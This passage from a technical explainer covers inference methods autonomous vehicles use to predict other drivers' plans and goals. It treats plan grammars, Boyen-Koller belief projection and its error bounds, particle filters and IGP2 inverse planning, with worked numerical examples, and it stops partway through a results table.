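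P(Right next | exit close)    = 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.70 = 0.93
```

Weighted by the new state probabilities, this is 75 per cent.

In the last phase, the algorithm writes the predictions into the tables and recomputes the termination entries from the bottom up. Right is now the only step left in the pass, so every second-level plan will end with the next step, and the termination entries for those plans rise to 1. The vehicle can then discard the observation. If the car returns to the middle lane, the probability that it was passing rises to 93 per cent in the next cycle.

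Besides being small, this example is simplified by keeping the intended exit fixed. The general algorithm lets hidden features change between steps, so it has to consider every pair of an earlier state and a later one.

### What a cycle costs

Write |R| for the number of states that remain possible after the vehicle has measured the visible features, which is 18 in the full traffic grammar. Pynadath and Wellman give these growth rates for the 37 productions (|P|), six levels (d) and at most three symbols per production (m):

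```
space:   |R| × |P| × d × m    =  18 × 37 × 6 × 3     ≈  12,000 entries
time:    |R|² × d × |P| × m   =  18² × 6 × 37 × 3    ≈  216,000 operations
```

The number of entries now grows linearly with the number of levels instead of exponentially. A seventh level would add about 2,000 entries, whereas it would multiply the size of the full table by 111.

A complete cycle took one second of processor time on a Sun workstation of the period. The operation count omits constant factors, such as the work of evaluating each production's probability function, so it is more useful for estimating how the time grows than for estimating the time itself. The same paper describes an air combat grammar in which the whole state is visible. With |R| = 1 and 34 productions, the formula gives only about 600 operations, and inference was indeed faster.

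One second was an achievement when approximate inference in general networks could take minutes, but it is too slow for a sudden cut-in. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres in that time.

These figures also exclude predicting the next state of the road. Computing a probability for each possible next state would take another |R| × |Σ| × |Q| operations, where |Σ| is the number of actions and |Q| the number of states. That is 18 × 7 × (6 × 10¹⁴), or nearly 10¹⁷. So the vehicle learns which action the driver will probably take, and must separately work out the few future positions that matter to it.

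### When separate tables are enough

The finishing rule doesn't guarantee that the levels separate. Consider three productions, invented for this purpose:

```
Pass       → ShiftLeft ShiftRight
MakeRoom   → Stay ShiftLeft ShiftRight
ShiftLeft  → Stay MoveLeft
```

A driver making room for a merging car holds the lane for one step, shifts left and later returns. Every shift to the left begins with one step of checking the mirrors. Suppose passing and making room are equally likely, and the car stays in its lane for the first step, as it would under either plan. ShiftLeft is now open in both cases, but the passing driver has checked the mirrors and is about to move, while the driver making room is about to check them.

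The tables for the second step list a probability of 50 per cent for each plan and each stage of ShiftLeft, but they don't record which stage goes with which plan. If the car now moves left, the driver must be passing, since a driver making room would still be checking the mirrors. But the upward pass computes a single likelihood of 0.5 for ShiftLeft and uses it for both plans, so the probability that the driver is passing stays at 50 per cent when it should be 100.

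The tables don't record when ShiftLeft began. In *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, Bui, Venkatesh and West (2011) prove that, in their model, the plans above a given subplan are independent of everything below it once the subplan, its start time and its starting state are known. If any of the three is unknown, the levels can remain dependent. With a small extension, their model can represent a PSDG.

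Bui and colleagues therefore expected the computation needed for exact PSDG inference to grow exponentially with the number of levels, which contradicts the formula above. Pynadath and Wellman refer to correctness proofs in Pynadath's doctoral thesis, but in their conference paper they state no condition that would exclude a grammar like the one with MakeRoom. The most natural reading is that their method does need as little computation as the formula gives, but its answers are exact only for grammars in which the tables lose no information.

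The smaller belief state is exact for the simplified driving grammar, because Pass appears in only one production, so the subplan is enough to determine what is above it. It may not be exact for the full grammar, where Left could be the first half of a pass on the left or the second half of a pass on the right. Any error is probably small, because the state includes the car's lane and sideways position, which show most of the driver's progress. Nobody could have checked this against the full table, which was far too large to compute.

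Sometimes the starting times are visible. Bui and colleagues tracked people in a building, where a plan for crossing a room ends when the person leaves the room, so an exact record of positions would also show when each plan started and stopped. On a highway, crossing a lane line marks one stage of a lane change, but nothing in the car's motion shows when the driver started waiting for a gap. When the times are hidden, Bui and colleagues fill them in by random sampling, so the answer is approximate.

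In *Linear Time Inference in Hierarchical HMMs*, Murphy and Paskin use the same finishing rule in a more general model, where a step can depend on every level above it. A true-or-false variable at each level records whether the plan there has finished, and the level above can change only when it has. Their exact method takes time proportional to the length of the recording, while the previous method took time proportional to the cube of the length. The time still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

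Storing only the legal chains of open plans, as suggested in the previous section, is a safer way to be exact because it keeps every link between levels. It would take several hundred thousand entries for all 18 states.

### What the vehicle can no longer ask or be told

Separate tables also limit which probabilities the vehicle can calculate. They give the probability that a driver is passing and the probability that the driver is waiting for a gap, but they do not reliably give the probability of both together. If each is 50 per cent, the joint probability could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent. A vehicle deciding whether to close the gap needs the joint probability, because a driver who is waiting in order to pass will accelerate into the gap. A full DBN could give any such joint probability for the present moment.

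The vehicle can also use only evidence about the state, such as a measured lane or speed, and not a statement about the plan. Pynadath and Wellman give the example of a driver in a convoy who radios an intended lane change, which would be direct evidence about a plan in the middle of the hierarchy. This evidence would create new links between the levels, and they expect that handling it would greatly increase the computation.

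A plan, in turn, can affect the state only through the driver's actions. This makes the indicator awkward to model, because a driver switches it on after deciding to pass, not because of any movement of the car. The full grammar handles this by adding signalling as an action, which completely determines the indicator. Adding actions for every feature that depends on a plan would take too much computation, and letting plans change the state directly would make the beliefs about different levels inseparable.

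### Manoeuvres that don't fit the grammar

A PSDG produces one action at a time, but drivers steer and accelerate at the same time. The full grammar alternates the two, which works fairly well because steering mostly affects the lane and accelerating mostly affects the speed, but it works badly for a driver who can reach a closing gap only by doing both at once. Saria and Mahadevan, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems*, extend the model of Bui and colleagues to concurrent actions by several agents. They assume that the agents are cooperating, which neighbouring drivers do only loosely.

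The grammar also requires steps to occur in a fixed order, but a driver heading for an exit may slow down before or after moving right. It cannot represent two interleaved plans, such as looking for a petrol station while overtaking a lorry. The 1999 model by Goldman and colleagues covers both partly ordered and interleaved plans, but Bui and colleagues point out that it lacks an analysis of how much computation recognition would take.

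A plan may contain itself only as its last item, as Drive does, because otherwise the hierarchy could become infinitely deep. This rules out a production such as Pass → Left Pass Right, which would describe a driver who overtakes a second car before returning from the first. The modeller would have to write the inner pass as a separate plan with its own level.

The permitted kind of recursion also loses information. A driver who is waiting for a gap repeats StartLeft at the same level, and the tables don't record the number of repeats. Ten seconds of waiting therefore have the same effect on the driver's next choice as one second, although real drivers lose patience. The modeller could add waiting time to the state, but it would be a hidden feature, because the vehicle can't see when the waiting began. *A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Bui, 2003) instead gives each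 plan an internal memory that changes from step to step, and again relies on sampling.

Drivers who react to the observing vehicle are probably the hardest to model. The grammar can represent a driver who pulls out because the vehicle has left a gap, since the state can include the vehicle's position and speed. But it can't properly represent a driver who pulls out expecting the vehicle to brake, when the vehicle's decision to brake depends on whether the driver pulls out. Pynadath and Wellman encountered this problem in air combat, where each pilot plans around the other, and concluded that even a grammar that adapted to changes in the other pilot's behaviour would be too weak.

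### How far faster computers help

The algorithm removes the exponential growth with depth, but not the growth with hidden features. Each added yes-or-no feature that the vehicle can't observe, such as whether the driver is distracted, doubles |R|, which doubles the size of the tables and quadruples the computation time. The next table starts from the one-second cycle on the Sun workstation and compares it with a computer 1,000 times as fast.

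| Added hidden features | Possible states | Table entries | Time on the Sun | Time if 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12,000 | 1 second | 1 millisecond |
| 3 | 144 | 96,000 | 1 minute | 0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 576 | 384,000 | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 10 | 18,432 | 12 million | 12 days | 17 minutes |

A thousandfold increase in speed allows only five more features, or three more if the vehicle needs a new belief every tenth of a second. Handling ten features at that rate would require a machine about ten million times faster than the Sun computer. Specialised hardware might manage this, because it can run the calculations for different pairs of states in parallel. Twenty features would require a machine a million times faster still. Memory is much less of a problem, since 12 million entries fit easily on a phone.

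The fourfold growth occurs when every feature can change at every step, but some features never or rarely change. A driver's aggressiveness is much the same from one minute to the next, so a program could skip nearly all the pairs of states in which it differs. Adding a feature that never changes would then only double the time, and adding ten would multiply it by about 1,000 instead of a million. This shortcut doesn't work for attention, because a distracted driver can look up at any moment.

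Poor sensing has the same effect as extra hidden features. The figure of 18 holds only if all the visible features are measured exactly. If a lorry hides a neighbouring car that could be in any of three lanes and travelling at any of ten speeds, |R| is 30 times as large and the computation takes 900 times as long. Bui and colleagues criticise the method for dealing with incomplete measurements by brute force, summing over every state that remains possible.

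These figures are for one observed driver. Running the algorithm separately for eight neighbouring cars takes eight times as much computation, which is feasible, but ignores any links between the drivers' hidden states. Tracking those states jointly would increase |R| to 18⁸ and the number of pairs of states to about 10²⁰, far too many for a vehicle to process at every step.

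## Approximate belief states and the errors they introduce

An observing vehicle can't store a joint belief about eight drivers, and a separate filter for each car ignores how the drivers affect one another. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first presented in 1998) proposes a compromise that lets the cars interact during each update but stores the result as if they were independent. This approximation adds a new error at every step, and much of the paper explains why the errors don't build up.

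### One projection, worked by hand

Each cycle has three steps:

```
propagate:   carry the stored belief forward through the full transition model
condition:   apply Bayes' rule to the new measurements
project:     compute the belief about each group of variables, and store only these
```

The hidden variables are divided into groups. A group might contain all the hidden variables of one car. The first two steps are the usual exact update, which leaves the groups correlated because drivers react to one another. Projection then replaces the updated belief with the nearest one in which the groups are independent.

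Suppose the middle lane has a single gap, with one car to the left of it and one to the right. Each driver can see the other, so usually one takes the gap and the other waits. Each cell of the next table gives the vehicle's belief before projection, then its belief afterwards. The numbers are invented.

| | Right driver takes the gap | Right driver waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left driver takes the gap | 2% → 20% | 48% → 30% | 50% |
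| Left driver waits | 38% → 20% | 12% → 30% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | |

Each projected figure is the product of its row and column totals. The top left cell, which is the probability that both drivers go for the gap, therefore rises from 2 per cent to 0.50 × 0.40, or 20 per cent. If both do go, they could collide. The totals don't change, so the vehicle still has the correct probability for each driver alone, but its belief no longer includes how the two drivers' choices are related. If the vehicle then learns that the right driver is taking the gap, the probability that the left driver is too should fall to 5 per cent, but the projected belief leaves it at 50 per cent.

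The next cycle corrects some of the error because the transition model still includes each driver's reaction to the other car. The propagate step therefore predicts that the left driver will probably wait after seeing the right car move. Two unconnected filters would also omit this reaction.

Boyen and Koller measure the damage by relative entropy. For an exact belief p and an approximation q, it is

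```
D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )
```

This is zero when the two agree, and large when q is very low for a state that is likely under p. It is 0.31 for the gap. In the earlier example where a lorry hid the car in front, the correlation was much weaker, so projecting that table would give only 0.014. By this measure, the product of the totals is closer to p than any other distribution in which the drivers are independent.

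### Why old errors fade

A vehicle that approximates its belief state twice a second does so 7,200 times an hour. The errors stay bounded because drivers' behaviour is partly random. If two observers disagree about whether a driver is changing lane now, they will disagree much less about whether the driver will be changing lane in ten seconds, because by then the driver will probably have finished any current lane change and may have started another.

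The mixing rate γ measures how quickly this happens. It compares the next-step probabilities from every pair of starting states, i and k, and takes the pair that overlaps least:

```
γ = min over i, k of  Σⱼ min[ P(j | i), P(j | k) ]
```

In the hand-worked lane-change filter, the smaller of the two states' probabilities of keeping lane at the next step is 0.10, and the smaller of their probabilities of changing lane is 0.005. The sum of these is γ, which is 0.105.

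Boyen and Koller's contraction theorem says that if p and q both pass through the same transition model and become p′ and q′, then

```
D(p′‖q′) ≤ (1 − γ) × D(p‖q)
```

The proof splits each transition into two stages. In the first, the process jumps to a special state with probability γ, and otherwise continues from where it was. After a jump, the next state doesn't depend on where the process started, so even beliefs that began far apart are identical for this part. Without a jump, the relative entropy between beliefs still can't grow, because by an older result a random transition never increases it.

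Relative entropy and ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two beliefs both shrink under the transition model. Conditioning on an observation can enlarge the Euclidean distance by any factor, but it doesn't increase relative entropy on average.

Now suppose each projection adds an error of at most ε. The latest error counts in full, the one before it has shrunk once, and so on:

```
ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + …  ≤  ε/γ
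```

With γ at 0.105, the expected total error never exceeds 9.5 times the error of one projection, no matter how long the drive lasts. An old error halves within about three seconds.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for a hidden feature that never changes. If a driver's aggressiveness is fixed, an aggressive driver and a calm one have no possible next state in common, so γ is zero and the bound is infinite. The bound is little better for the driver's intended exit, which rarely changes. Errors in these beliefs won't fade with time alone, but new observations can still correct them.

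Adding variables also weakens the bound. Ten yes-or-no variables that each flip with probability 0.05 have a mixing rate of 0.10 individually, but together their rate is at most 0.0003. Boyen and Koller recover much of this loss by using the fact that the stored belief treats the groups as independent. If no group depends on more than r groups or influences more than q, counting itself in both cases, the rate is at least

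```
γ* = (γ / r)^q
```

In a line of cars where each driver reacts to the car in front, r and q are both 2. With γ still 0.105 for each car, γ* is about 0.003 and the bound is about 360ε. The bound worsens most when a group influences many others, because traces of its old state then remain in all of them.

### The freeway experiment

Boyen and Koller tested the method on the BAT network, which comes from Berkeley's simulated automated taxi and has a belief state of ten variables. The network describes one vehicle, so the results show the effect of splitting up a single car's variables, not of separating one car's variables from another's.

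They divided the ten variables into two groups of five that affect each other only weakly. On a workstation of the period, a step took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.72 seconds for exact inference. Over a typical run the relative entropy averaged 0.0007, with a few spikes, the highest reaching 0.065. By a standard inequality, a relative entropy of 0.0007 means that no event's probability is wrong by more than about two percentage points, while at 0.065 it could be wrong by as much as 18 points.

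The observations came from simulating the network itself, so the errors measure how far the approximation is from exact inference in the same model, not how well the model describes real drivers.

Boyen and Koller then compared three ways of grouping the variables, averaging the error over eight runs:

| Group sizes | Speed relative to exact inference | Theoretical rate γ* | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
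| 5 + 5 | 15 times | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1 | 20 times | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |
| 3 + 3 + 4 | 20 times | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The second grouping split up the two groups of five. This made the method slightly faster, but it separated strongly correlated variables, and the average error rose 25-fold. The third grouping ignored the structure of the network and did far worse. The theorem covers only the first grouping, because in the other two some variables affect variables in another group within the same time step.

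The guarantee is very weak even for the first grouping. With γ* at 4 × 10⁻⁸, the bound is 25 million times the error of a single projection. The theorem would guarantee the measured average error of 0.0007 only if each projection added less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹. It explains why errors need not accumulate, but an engineer couldn't use it to certify this network.

Real errors are smaller partly because the mixing rate describes the worst pair of states, which may rarely matter. The theorem also doesn't account for errors that observations correct, and in the experiments the average error was typically much lower with observations than without them. According to Murphy's *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2002), the method works best when observations are exact or the next state doesn't depend on the present one, and worst when observations are uninformative and the process is deterministic. A driver who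 has a fixed intended exit and is hidden behind a lorry is close to the worst case.

The bound is also an average over all possible observations, so the error can be much larger after a very unlikely sequence, although it then shrinks again. This is a serious limitation on the road, where many dangerous observations are unlikely.

For example, two cars side by side might each have a 1 per cent chance of swerving in the next second, nearly always because of debris that both drivers can see and the observing vehicle can't. If the probability that both swerve is 0.9 per cent, projection reduces it to 0.01 per cent. When one car swerves, the other's probability of swerving should rise to 90 per cent, but under the projected belief it stays at 1 per cent. The relative entropy of this projection is still only 0.045, a seventh of the figure for the gap, because relative entropy is an average and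 can be low despite a large error about a rare event.

### An emergency stop in front of another car

A second paper, *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (Boyen and Koller, 1999), analyzes how much error each projection adds, using cars on a freeway as its main example. For two groups, the error equals their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one would reduce uncertainty about the other. In ordinary driving, one car affects another only slightly within a single step, so little mutual information builds up between projections.

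The paper derives a bound from this, but it is loose. If two drivers have 90 possible states each, and changing one driver's state can shift at most 1 per cent of the probability over the other's next state, the bound on the error is 3 × ln(8,100) × 0.01, or 0.27. That is almost as large as the loss in the gap example, although these drivers barely interact.

Some correlations have a shared cause, such as roadworks or bad weather. Boyen and Koller suggest adding a variable for the overall traffic and treating the cars as independent once its value is known. This works best if the traffic changes more slowly than the individual cars. In their 1998 paper, they had already tested overlapping groups, which allow this kind of link, on a model of a water purification plant. The overlap reduced the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015, but each step took about two and a half times as long.

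An emergency stop directly in front of another car needs a different remedy. The driver behind has to brake or swerve at once, so the two cars' states become strongly correlated within one or two time steps. Always keeping such cars in one group would avoid the error, but almost any two cars on a road may come close at some point, so the groups would become too large.

Boyen and Koller therefore join the two cars' groups only when a strong interaction occurs. Their model has a yes-or-no variable for each such pair, which switches between a weak and a strong version of the transition probabilities. After the strong interaction ends, the algorithm keeps the groups together for d more steps and then separates them. The error from separating them is at most

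```
ln|X| × [ (1 − γ₁)^d × (1 − γ₂)^d  +  a term for ordinary weak interaction ]
```

Here |X| is the number of joint states, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the mixing rates of the two cars in ordinary driving. The first term shrinks exponentially with d. If each driver is either keeping or changing lane, with the earlier mixing rate of 0.105, this term falls below 0.01 after 23 half-second steps, or 11.5 seconds. For features that change slowly, such as aggressiveness, the coupling would have to last much longer.

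Tracking two such drivers jointly takes a table of 8,100 entries, and adding a third raises this to 729,000. In dense traffic, new strong interactions may begin before the old couplings expire, in which case the merged groups grow towards the full joint table. The algorithm can also merge more cars than the two that are interacting, because it arranges the groups in a hierarchy and joins whole branches.

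The vehicle also has to notice the interaction. Boyen and Koller assume that it can, and mention an indicator as one reliable sign that a car is about to change lane. A vehicle can also anticipate interactions that its own actions will cause. The general test is to compute how much error tracking the cars separately would introduce, which they say takes a lot of computation. An emergency stop is easy to detect if the vehicle can see the braking car, but if a lorry hides that car, the first visible sign may be a following car swerving.

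The order of the steps determines what the vehicle can infer from the swerve. The 1998 method conditions on the observation before projecting, so the swerve can still raise the probability that the hidden car has stopped. The 1999 version projects first, which can prevent this inference. In the earlier lorry example, seeing car B pull out raised the probability that A's driver wanted the exit, from 30 to 56 per cent. A vehicle that separated the two cars before using that observation would leave the probability at 30 per cent.

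The 1999 paper proves its bounds but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how long a coupling real traffic would need.

### When one exact step is already too much

Boyen and Koller's method still does an exact update between projections, and this can be slow when many variables influence one another. Murphy and Weiss (2013), in *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs*, a paper dating from 2001, avoid that update. They compute each variable's new probabilities directly from the separate beliefs about the variables that influence it. For N drivers with Q states each, where F earlier states influence each driver, the work per step grows as

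```
N × Q^(F+1)
```

If each driver's state depends on their own last state and that of the driver in front, updating eight drivers with 90 possible states each would take about 6 million operations per step. This requires assuming that the drivers' states are independent after the update and also during it.

Murphy and Weiss compared the methods on a model of freeway congestion, trained on real traffic data, with ten locations that were each either congested or free-flowing. Their method gave smaller errors than Boyen and Koller's when they repeated the calculation several times and blended each result with the previous one to stop it oscillating. However, the repeated passes use later observations as well as earlier ones, and a vehicle doesn't have the later ones when it must act. Boyen and Koller's method was slower than exact inference on models of this type with fewer than 11 locations.

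### Particle filters and rare plans

A particle filter replaces probability tables with a large set of complete guesses about the hidden state, called particles. One particle might be "the driver ahead wants the next exit and is waiting for a gap, and the driver behind is about to pass". Each particle has a weight, and the filter repeats three operations:

```
move:       draw each particle's next state at random from the transition model
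weigh:      multiply its weight by the likelihood of the new observation
resample:   if a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set of particles,
            choosing each in proportion to its weight, and make the weights equal
```

The probability that a driver is passing is the total weight of the particles in which that driver is passing. Hamlet and Crane's stop-sign program works in much the same way. Because each particle describes all the cars together, the filter can represent two drivers competing for a gap without first choosing which cars to group.

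To decide when to resample, the filter can estimate how many particles are still useful:

```
N_eff = 1 / Σ wᵢ²       (the weights wᵢ add up to one)
```

With 1,000 equal weights this gives 1,000, and if one particle has all the weight it gives 1.

The main danger is losing a rare hypothesis. If a plan has a probability of 0.1 per cent and the filter draws 1,000 particles, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains it. Resampling creates the same risk again, because a particle of average weight has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving no copy. The transition model may later reintroduce a lost manoeuvre. But if the driver's intended exit is fixed in the model, no later evidence can restore the true exit once the last particle containing it is gone.

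Adding particles helps, but the filter needs more of them the rarer the plan is. To have a 95 per cent chance of including a one-in-100,000 plan at least once, it needs about 300,000 particles.

Murphy describes several remedies. The filter can use the new observation when it chooses each particle's next state, which wastes fewer particles on states that don't fit. It can also reserve a little probability for every state consistent with the evidence. In fault diagnosis, where a fault may be rare but serious, he recommends considering how serious each fault is when choosing samples. An observing vehicle that did this would always keep some particles in which the next car is about to pull out, and give them low weights so that the overall probabilities stay correct.

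Murphy also points out that Boyen and Koller's method works best where a simple particle filter works worst, when behaviour is very random and measurements are very precise. Under these conditions, old errors fade quickly from a projected belief, but particles scatter widely and few land near the measurement. A hybrid method that keeps a separate set of particles for each group of variables reduces sampling error but brings back the error of assuming the groups are independent.

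### Sampling only part of the belief

Bui and colleagues reduce the number of variables the filter must sample. Their abstract hidden Markov model describes each plan as a policy. A policy applies in certain states, selects lower-level policies with probabilities that depend on the current state, and may stop at certain destinations. The lowest-level policies are elementary actions.

The theorem in the previous section shows that the levels separate once the observer knows when and in which state each policy started, so each particle contains a guess at that history. Given the guess, the beliefs about the policies form a chain of small tables, one per level, which the program updates exactly. This combination of sampling and exact updating is a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter. Its sampling error doesn't grow with the depth of the hierarchy, because extra levels add only to the part the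 program computes exactly.

Bui and colleagues compared the combined method with a filter that sampled every level, using noisy position readings from a simulated person walking through a building. With the same number of particles, the combined method's random error in the estimated probabilities was about a fifth as large. Each of its particles took longer to update, but it still reached the same accuracy in about an eighth of the computing time.

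In a second test, six cameras followed people through a corridor, a laboratory and two offices, and the gain was about fivefold. When one person stopped beside a computer, "using the computer" and "passing through" started out equally probable, and the probability of "using the computer" rose as the person stayed. Both tests measured indoor movement, so the gain on a highway could be larger or smaller.

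The exact part also keeps rare plans in the belief. If a policy has a probability of 0.1 per cent given a particle's history, the particle stores that probability, and later observations can raise it. The particle set can still lose a rare history, such as one in which the driver gave up a pass a second ago.

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, divide the problem the other way round. They sample a moving agent's goal and arrival time, and use a Kalman filter to calculate the motion that each sample implies. When too few particles remain useful, the particle filter copies the best ones and restarts some others at random places, so it can recover a goal that had lost all its particles. Their simulations do not involve traffic, but they show a problem that also arises there. With three almost equally likely goals, the most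 probable one is wrong about two times in three, and the average of the goals can be as misleading as the single bell curve centred on the debris. A vehicle should therefore keep the whole distribution instead of a single best guess.

### Pruning and recent driving models

Another way to save computation is to delete improbable events. Marwitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising the Future*, keep only the most probable transitions from each state, up to a total probability p, and rescale them. They prove that the error, measured as the largest mistake in the probability of any event, is at most

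```
(1 − p) / γ
```

where γ is again the mixing rate. In their tests on general models, keeping 90 per cent of the probability made inference at least ten times faster, with an error below 0.09.

In the hand-worked lane-change filter, a driver who is keeping lane starts a lane change with probability 0.005 at each step, so a program with p set to 0.99 deletes that transition. The error bound is then 0.01/0.105, or about 0.095. Without observations, the actual long-run error is only about 0.05, because drivers spend about 5 per cent of their time changing lane. That error is within the bound, but the filter can no longer recognise the start of any lane change, whatever the sensors measure.

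Recent driving systems mostly use small sets of possibilities. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) assigns a probability to each of a driver's possible intents. It describes the motion under each intent with bell curves, which also supply the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. This resembles the interacting multiple model filter for lane changes. In *Vec-QMDP* (2026), the belief consists of possible future paths from a learned predictor, and the planner simulates the scene with sampled paths for all the other vehicles. The predictor determines whether these samples show that only one of two drivers will take a gap.

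*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) further compresses a set of particles into a fixed-length list of numbers for a decision-making program. The compression ignores the order of the particles, which carries no information, but training determines what else it discards, so it is harder to tell in advance which hypotheses will be missing. The method is not specific to traffic.

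The next table compares the main representations.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it discards | When that hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint table | every combination of hidden states | nothing | with several cars or many hidden features, when the table becomes too large |
| Separate tables for each plan level (Pynadath and Wellman) | the probability of each plan and stage, for every possible state | links between a subplan's stage and the plan above it | when two plans share a subplan but started it at different times |
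| Independent groups (Boyen and Koller) | probabilities within each group | correlations between groups | when two drivers compete for one gap or react to the same hidden hazard |
| Groups coupled after a strong interaction (Boyen and Koller) | the link between two cars for a limited time | weak links, and the strong one after separation | when the vehicle detects the interaction late, or traffic is dense |
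| Particles | complete combinations, with their correlations | combinations that no particle contains | when a rare plan turns out to be the true one |
| Sampled histories with exact plan probabilities (Bui and colleagues) | every plan that is possible given a sampled history | histories that no particle contains | when a plan began or ended at an unlikely moment |
| Most probable transitions only (Marwitz and colleagues) | common changes of state | rare changes of state | when a driver who was keeping lane starts to change lane |
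| Sampled future paths (*Vec-QMDP*) | several possible futures for the surrounding cars | futures that the predictor misses or the planner doesn't sample | when a driver does something the predictor rated as very unlikely |

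## Inferring a goal by planning as the other driver would

A plan grammar can recognise only the plans that someone has written into it. Inverse planning replaces the written plans with a planner, a program that finds the most efficient way to reach a given goal. The observing vehicle runs the planner from the other car's position, once for each goal the driver might have, and compares the results with what that car has done. A goal becomes more probable if the observed movement would be a sensible way to reach it.

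### From a library of plans to a planner

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, gave their program a list of candidate goals and a list of possible actions, with the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The program plans for each goal twice, first without restrictions and then with the observed actions included in the order they occurred. If the second plan costs more than the first, the observed actions are not part of a lowest-cost plan for that goal, so the program rejects the goal.

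In one example, someone starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees the person go from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so only I and K remain.

A planner can also combine goals. The driving grammar couldn't represent a driver who looks for a petrol station while overtaking a lorry, because the two plans interleave. A planner needs only the combined goal on its list and works out the order of the steps itself. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016, written in 2009) shows how to translate a plan library into actions and goals that a planner can use, so little is lost by giving up the library.

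The 2009 method assumes that people never take a longer route than necessary, so a single detour can rule out the true goal. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For a goal G and observed actions O, they compare the cheapest plan that includes O with the cheapest plan that doesn't:

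```
P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp( −β × [cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)] )
```

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals on a path that isn't optimal for any of them. After six steps, following the observed path has a cost 3.2 higher than not following it if the goal is A, and 0.8 higher if it is C. With β at 1, the observed path has a probability of 4 per cent under goal A and 30 per cent under goal C. Goal C is therefore favoured over A, but A is not ruled out.

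The experiments used planning puzzles and simulated tasks, not driving. On a puzzle with 20 possible goals, a fast planner that accepts imperfect plans took about 53 seconds, while one that guarantees an optimal plan took 20 to 35 minutes. Applying the method to driving required a planner with far fewer choices to search.

### Turning a difference in reward into a probability

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, adapted the idea to traffic in a system called IGP2. It generates possible goals from the road layout, mainly the visible end of the car's own road and of each road connected to it. It can also add goals that depend on the traffic, such as stopping to let someone in. For each goal, it then makes two plans:

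```
r̂ = reward of the best route from where the vehicle first saw the car
r̄ = reward of the path the car has really taken, plus the best route onwards

likelihood of the movement, given the goal = exp( β × (r̄ − r̂) ),   with β = 1
```

The reward combines travel time, smoothness, the curvature of the path and the distance to the car in front. If the driver has behaved ideally for a goal, r̄ equals r̂ and the likelihood is 1, while delays and unnecessary swerves lower it.

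The planner keeps its search short by using predefined sequences of manoeuvres. "Exit right", for example, means following the lane to the exit, giving way if necessary and turning. The planner assumes that all other cars keep their lane and speed, and it doesn't check for collisions. A human still has to define the sequences, but not the ways drivers combine them.

Suppose a car has moved from the middle lane to the right lane and slowed slightly. Its driver may want to take the exit or continue on the highway. The rewards below are invented.

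| | Exit | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Best route from the first observed position (r̂) | −20.0 | −15.0 |
| Path so far, plus the best route onwards (r̄) | −20.2 | −17.0 |
| Difference | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Likelihood | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Posterior, if both goals were equally likely | 86% | 14% |
| Posterior, if one driver in five exits here | 60% | 40% |

Exiting has the lower total reward, but that doesn't make it a less likely goal, because the method compares the driver's route to each goal only with the best route to that goal. Moving right barely reduced the reward for an exiting driver but reduced it considerably for a continuing one.

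Context affects the inference through the planner. If a slow lorry had been blocking the middle lane, moving right would also have been a reasonable way to continue. The two differences would then be nearly equal, and the belief would stay close to the prior.

IGP2's formula leaves out one kind of evidence that the 2010 formula uses. Suppose a car is in the right lane just before the exit, and a continuing driver could use any lane equally well. The right lane is ideal for both goals, so IGP2 assigns both a likelihood of 1, and the car's position doesn't change the odds of an exit. Under the 2010 formula, the probability of seeing the car in the right lane is 1 if the driver is exiting, because an exiting driver has to be there. The probability is one half if the driver is continuing, because plans that use the right lane are as good as plans that avoid it. The car's position therefore doubles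 the odds of an exit.

### IGP2 in simulated traffic

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated scenes, with 100 variations of each:

- On a multi-lane road, a car ahead moves from the left lane to the right, which would make no sense if it were going straight on. IGP2 infers that it will exit and slow down, so the observing vehicle changes lane early.
- At a junction, a car on the main road slows down and waits. Stopping would be irrational unless the driver wanted to turn across the oncoming traffic, so the observing vehicle predicts that the car will wait and pulls out.
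- On a roundabout, a car moves to the outer lane and slows, which suggests that it will leave at the next exit.
- In a queue at a traffic light, a car stops early and leaves a gap. IGP2 adds "stop here" as a possible goal and concludes that the driver is letting the observing vehicle in.

In every variation, the probability IGP2 assigned to the true goal rose as the car moved. In the first and third scenes, it rose even when the researchers deleted the whole lane change from the observations, because IGP2 used its planner to fill in the missing motion.

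The next table gives the average time in seconds that the observing vehicle took to complete each scene. All three versions used the same search program to plan the vehicle's own manoeuvres, but only IGP2 inferred the other drivers' goals. The other two assumed that each car would keep its lane and speed, and the more cautious one also made the observing vehicle give way until all oncoming priority traffic had passed.

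| Scene | IGP2 | Other cars keep a constant speed | Always wait for priority traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change before an exit | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Junction | 7.2 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
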